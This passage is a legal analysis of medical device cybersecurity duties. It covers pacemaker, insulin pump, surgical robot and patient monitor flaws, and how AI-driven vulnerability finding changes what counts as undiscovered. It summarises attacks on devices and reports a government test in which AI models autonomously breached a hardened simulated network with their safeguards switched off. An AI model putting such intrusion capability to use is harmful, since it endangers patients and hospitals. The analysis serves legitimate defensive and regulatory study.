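In *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators* (May 2008), Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues described radio attacks on a Medtronic defibrillator, an implant that corrects dangerous heart rhythms. The model had been on sale in the United States since 2003. In the laboratory, the researchers could read a patient's data and change the implant's settings without the equipment that doctors use. They also proposed defences that would not drain the battery.

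In August 2017, Abbott recalled about 465,000 pacemakers because of similar weaknesses. The recall covered six models that Abbott had acquired with St. Jude Medical that January (Mezher, 2017, *Abbott Recalls 465,000 Pacemakers for Cybersecurity Patch*). Patients kept their implants and had new software installed during a visit to a clinic.

The dispute over these pacemakers had begun a year earlier, in August 2016, when Muddy Waters, an investment firm that bets on falling share prices, published a report on the alleged flaws. St. Jude contested the claims and sued for defamation, as The Washington Times (2017) reported. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Department of Homeland Security investigated, and St. Jude fixed some of the flaws in January 2017, according to SecurityWeek. The FDA approved the pacemaker update on 23 August and announced it on 29 August.

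Nine years and three months passed between the 2008 conference and that announcement. This interval measures the response time of the whole industry, because Halperin and colleagues had studied another company's product. St. Jude issued a first fix about five months after the allegations about its own devices, and the pacemaker update came about a year after them.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed three pacemaker flaws in its advisory *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017). A nearby attacker could bypass the check on who was sending commands, or drain the battery by repeatedly waking the radio. Two of the models sent patient information without encryption. An attacker would have needed considerable skill, but engineers had known about all three kinds of mistake for years.

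By May 2015, researchers were already writing that many modern implants had such weaknesses, citing the 2008 study as evidence. The finding was therefore fairly well established more than two years before the recall, but practice lagged behind. Nextgov's *FDA alerts on pacemaker recall for cyber flaw* (2017) reports that Josh Corman, a security expert at the Atlantic Council, told FCW that the FDA had issued similar notices before, but never for an implant. Until then, a manufacturer that looked only at what regulators had demanded of its competitors could have concluded that nobody expected much of it.

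Some of the delay in reaching patients was sensible. Installing the update took about three minutes, but it could erase a pacemaker's settings or, at worst, stop the device working. Abbott's medical advisers suggested that doctors discuss the update at the patient's next regular appointment. For patients who depend on their pacemakers, they advised doctors to consider updating only where a temporary replacement was at hand. These risks did not apply to pacemakers that Abbott had not yet built, and those made from 28 August 2017 came with the new software. Section 17.2 governs development and manufacture, so a manufacturer that kept building the old version could not justify doing so by the risk of updating an implant.

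### Insulin pumps that nobody could update

In August 2011, the security researcher Jay Radcliffe, who has diabetes, warned that a hacker could disable a Medtronic insulin pump. Almost eight years later, on 27 June 2019, the FDA announced a recall of several older Medtronic models in *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019).

According to ACP's *Cybersecurity warning issued for certain insulin pumps* (2019), someone nearby could connect to certain Medtronic insulin pumps by radio and change their settings. About 4,000 patients in the United States had one of these pumps and had to switch to other models because Medtronic could not update them. The company had no confirmed reports of anyone interfering with insulin delivery, according to News 9's *Medtronic Recalls Insulin Pumps Because Hackers Could Hijack Device*.

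Radcliffe warned that outsiders could disable a pump, while the recall was about outsiders changing its settings, so the two may have involved different flaws. But a manufacturer that learned in 2011 that outsiders could interfere with its pump had an obvious reason to examine the rest of the radio link. By 2019 it also offered better-protected models, so secure design was evidently feasible.

A manufacturer that sells a pump it cannot update is relying on nobody finding a serious flaw in it. Selling such a pump would be hard to reconcile with the MDR's life cycle and information security principles in section 17.2, unless the manufacturer had a realistic plan for replacing the pumps.

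### A surgical robot in a university laboratory

Much of Ludvigsen and Nagaraja's list of attacks comes from experiments at the University of Washington, which Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015) describe in *To Make a Robot Secure*. They tested the Raven II, a two-armed robot that a surgeon controls over a network. The Raven II was a research platform at 12 universities, so the results do not show that any hospital robot had the same flaws.

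The researchers connected an extra computer to the network between the controls and the robot. Twenty engineering and computer science students used the robot to move rubber blocks across a pegboard, a simplified version of a test for surgeons. When the extra computer delayed the commands by varying amounts, the task took about five times as long on average. When it altered the commands, most of the students tested noticed. They adjusted within about a second and a half, even when it reversed the robot's arms completely.

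The computer could also take over the robot, because the robot accepted valid-looking commands from any source. Bonaci and colleagues called this "almost certainly a development oversight" and easy to fix. They considered the emergency stop, which the designers had added to protect patients, a harder problem. It halts the robot when a command would move an arm too fast or too far, and an attacker could trigger it repeatedly until surgery became impossible.

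Ordinary encryption and authentication would have prevented many of the attacks. On an average computer, encryption used about 3,000 kilobytes of extra memory and put no noticeable load on the processor. Bonaci and colleagues doubted that the robot's video could be encrypted without slowing it too much, but they recommended authenticating every message as a minimum.

The defences were old, yet the researchers wrote in 2015 that security had not yet been a concern in this kind of surgery. Later research did not settle the matter. *Raven* (2019), an overview of work on the robots, calls online attackers a very important issue that was only beginning to attract attention. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026) addresses how to detect false commands on the same robot, more than 11 years after the first experiments.

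No regulator had to recall the Raven II, so there is no delay to calculate. After May 2015, no manufacturer of commercial robots could plausibly claim that forged commands were unknown in the field.

### A patient monitor that called an outside address

On 30 January 2025, the FDA and CISA warned hospitals about the CMS8000, a bedside monitor from the Chinese company Contec. Once connected to the internet, the monitor sent patient data to a fixed outside address and could download and run files from there. CISA called this a back door, but the security company Claroty thought careless design was more likely, because the address appeared in the manual.

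The public learned of the problem from the regulators, so there was no delay between publication and action. But someone had written the function into the software. The Medical Device Coordination Group counts a manufacturer's own knowledge as relevant to the state of the art, and a company can hardly argue that its industry didn't know what the company's own product did.

| Device | Became public | Action | Delay | Grade of threat |
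|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted heart devices generally | May 2008 | First recall of implants, August 2017 | 9 years 3 months | 3 at first: an attack on implants known only from research |
| St. Jude pacemakers | August 2016 | First fix in January 2017, pacemaker update in August | 5 months and 1 year | 2 before publication, 1 afterwards |
| Medtronic insulin pumps | August 2011 | Recall, June 2019 | Almost 8 years | 2 before the warning, 1 afterwards if the flaw was the same |
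| Raven II research robot | May 2015 | No recall | None to calculate | Mostly 2; misuse of the emergency stop is closer to 3 |
| Contec patient monitor | January 2025 | Warning, January 2025 | None | 2 for the public; the manufacturer's own design |

None of the devices faced a kind of attack that nobody had thought of. This is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because these are famous cases and an attack cannot be listed until somebody has thought of it. The table is better evidence about the two parts of Ludvigsen and Nagaraja's limit, which are what the industry did not know and what it was not expected to do. The industry's ignorance of a threat could seldom have excused a manufacturer for long. Several manufacturers might still have been excused for years because the industry was not expected to act on the threat, if other manufacturers set that expectation.

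Ludvigsen and Nagaraja built their list partly on the Raven II experiments and argue that section 17.2 should cover hijacked controls and altered instructions. So their examples fit an expectation set by published security research better than one set by competitors. They would probably not excuse manufacturers who overlooked these threats.

### Attackers backed by states

Ludvigsen and Nagaraja think that states are "impossible to include" among the attackers a manufacturer must defend against. In their model, a state has the most resources and can cause every kind of failure. The model also covers criminals, terrorists, disgruntled employees and rival manufacturers.

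An exclusion that depends on the attacker's identity is difficult to apply, because section 17.2 governs what a manufacturer does before anyone attacks. When its engineers decide whether to authenticate a dose-limit file, they do not know who will forge one, and often nobody knows afterwards either. The central case in Ludvigsen and Nagaraja's paper is an attack where nobody can identify the attacker, so the exclusion would be useless in the situation they set out to analyse. They also describe attacks through intermediate equipment, such as a hacked smart light bulb that changes the lighting until a robot misreads its camera images.

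Engineers usually classify attackers by what they can do. IEC 62443, a family of standards for industrial control systems, defines four security levels:

| Level | What the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental violations |
| 2 | Deliberate attacks by simple means, with few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| 3 | Sophisticated attacks with moderate resources, skills specific to control systems and moderate motivation |
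| 4 | Sophisticated attacks with extensive resources, skills specific to control systems and high motivation |

Practitioners often associate level 4 with states, but its definition does not mention them. The definition also treats a very capable attacker as one to design against when the possible harm justifies it, which counts against the claim that such attackers cannot be taken into account.

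The comparison doesn't prove that a pump has to meet level 4. The IEC based its health software standard, IEC 81001-5-1, on the part of the family about developing products securely, and the four levels are in other parts. A manufacturer could reasonably choose a lower level for a thermometer than for a pump that can kill a patient.

A recent British experiment casts some doubt on the idea of a uniquely powerful attacker. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that two AI models from OpenAI broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The institute had reported the first success by any model on a small, weakly defended network as recently as April.

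Zero Energy had stronger defences. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network whose designers had modelled the threats, reviewed the security and left no deliberate way in, so the models had to find one. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

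The conditions favoured the attacker because the institute had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the models from helping with attacks, no security team was watching the network, and an error in the set-up gave the models a head start. The result therefore does not show that a member of the public could use these models to break into a hospital. The target was also not a medical device. But a bedside pump usually has no security team watching it either, and an attacker inside the hospital's network has already done much of the work needed to reach the pump.

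"Immense power" is a poor boundary for a legal duty if an attack that once took a skilled team can now cost $50, because the boundary would move every time the models improved. A pump might have to withstand an attack in 2027 that its manufacturer could have dismissed in 2025 as something only a state could carry out.

A better test is what defending against the threat would involve. Correcting a published flaw is easy, whoever might use it. But a manufacturer may have no practical defence against agents who secretly replace chips on their way to the factory, and section 17.2 should not require one. This test keeps the sensible part of Ludvigsen and Nagaraja's exclusion, much as their use of *force majeure* does in Danish law, but bases it on the lack of a reasonable defence.

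### What AI bug-finding does to "undiscovered"

The models that help attackers can also search a manufacturer's code before the device is sold. In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Hospitals were among the likely targets. The signatories also wrote that AI was giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses "that have accumulated for years", as Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reported. Several signatories sell AI or security services and so gain if hospitals take the warning seriously, but the British results broadly support it.

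The buffer overflow in the pump is still an undiscovered flaw of a familiar kind, but the cost of finding it changes. In the invented example of Hand's formula, the manufacturer could stop after four weeks of fuzz testing, because another four would have cost €40,000 and prevented only €12,000 of expected harm. Suppose an AI model can now review the code for €2,000 and find half of the remaining flaws. The review would also prevent €12,000 of expected harm, at a twentieth of the price of more fuzzing, and a manufacturer that skipped it would be careless.

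Attackers can run the same review if they obtain the pump's software. If that raised the chance of an attack from 2% to 10%, the review would be worth €60,000. Leaving the flaw undiscovered would then be much harder to justify, even though the code has not changed.

The readings of section 17.2 differ on when AI review becomes compulsory. If the duty follows the industry's expectations, manufacturers can wait until notified bodies or their competitors treat it as normal. If the duty follows the best techniques on the market, it applies once a suitable tool is on sale and has worked on comparable code. A tool that produces hundreds of false alarms might not meet that condition. Manufacturers must also check that each correction is safe, because a correction can itself be dangerous, as the pacemaker update shows.

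AI complicates the development risk defence because a flaw found with a later tool was not necessarily discoverable when the software was sold. A patient's expert in 2032 might run a new model on software sold in 2027 and find an overflow in minutes. To defeat the defence, the patient would still need to show that a method accessible in 2027 could have found it. This is easy for an ordinary overflow, because fuzz testing already existed. For a subtle flaw that emerges only when several components interact, the case could depend on whether the tool that found it was accessible in 2027.

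A model that existed in 2027 only inside an AI company should not count, because the manufacturer could not have used it. But under the 2024 directive, knowledge gained while the manufacturer can still update the pump probably counts too. If the model goes on sale in 2028, a manufacturer that never uses it to check its older pumps may lose the defence, even for a flaw that nobody outside the AI company could have found when the pumps were sold.

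There is little official advice on this for devices. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that, after the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now, but the centre does not regulate devices. The EU's guidance on device security, last revised in July 2020, predates these tools, so it does not help a notified body decide whether a manufacturer that did not use one has searched enough. Its general requirement for testing still applies.

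### Cryptographic weaknesses that two companies are withholding

In July 2026, Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had discovered with its model Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared secret key. Neither affected any system in use, but from the day of publication, anyone choosing a signature scheme for a pump could have read about the problem with HAWK.

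The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 are harder to classify as known or unknown. The companies have told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods, and they have not said exactly when they found the weaknesses.

Suppose the pump checks its dose-limit files with one of the affected methods. Two companies and the US government now know of a weakness that the pump's manufacturer cannot look up. This weakness does not fit the four grades well. The kind of flaw is familiar, because mathematicians have broken ciphers for centuries, but the ordinary ways of finding it had failed. A manufacturer can pay someone to search for a buffer overflow, but here it could only have relied on cryptographers, who had missed the weakness too.

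Two AI companies knew of the weakness before the announcement, but that did not make it known to the device industry. Nor was their knowledge accessible under the European Court of Justice's 1997 test for the development risk defence. It resembles unpublished research in a company's own laboratory, which an English judge gave as an example of inaccessible knowledge. A manufacturer that sold the pump in November 2026 should therefore be able to use the defence against a claim based purely on this weakness. The defence would be less secure if the patient could also rely on the published danger from quantum computers, since the same replacement would have dealt with both problems.

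The announcement made public that some widely used cryptography is weak and that NIST's post-quantum standards are not affected, but not which methods are weak or how to attack them. The manufacturer does not need those details to protect the pump, because Anthropic and OpenAI have named a safe alternative and both support the US government's call to adopt it faster.

That should matter a good deal in court, because in the BMW airbag case the German Federal Court of Justice thought the defence failed if the general risk of a design was discoverable, even when the particular flaw was not. A manufacturer that sells a new pump with old signatures in 2027 will know of a general risk in public-key cryptography older than the post-quantum standards. It could reply that the warning is too vague, since the companies have not named the algorithms and many older methods may be sound. This reply is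 fairly good for the first weeks, when nobody could have redesigned and tested a pump, but it gets weaker with each month the manufacturer does nothing.

The case also shows a problem with the wording of Ludvigsen and Nagaraja's limit, which excludes what the industry does not know *or* what others do not expect of it. Pump manufacturers do not know what the weakness is, so a literal reading could excuse them even if regulators and notified bodies expect them to replace the affected cryptography. That reading can't be right, because governments sometimes have good reasons to tell an industry what to do before they tell it why, and a manufacturer can follow clear instructions without understanding the mathematics.

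The case for excluding states is strongest when they keep a weakness secret. An intelligence agency that knew of such a weakness before anyone had warned the public could compromise a pump even if its manufacturer had done everything right. The manufacturer would have complied with section 17.2 because the knowledge was inaccessible and no official had told it to change anything. The same would be true if a lone criminal had found the weakness first.

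The companies do not expect their lead to last, and they point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research. If another group finds and publishes the same weaknesses, every device that uses the affected methods will have a published flaw from that day. A manufacturer that has already begun to replace those methods will then have far less to explain than one that waited for the algorithms to be named.
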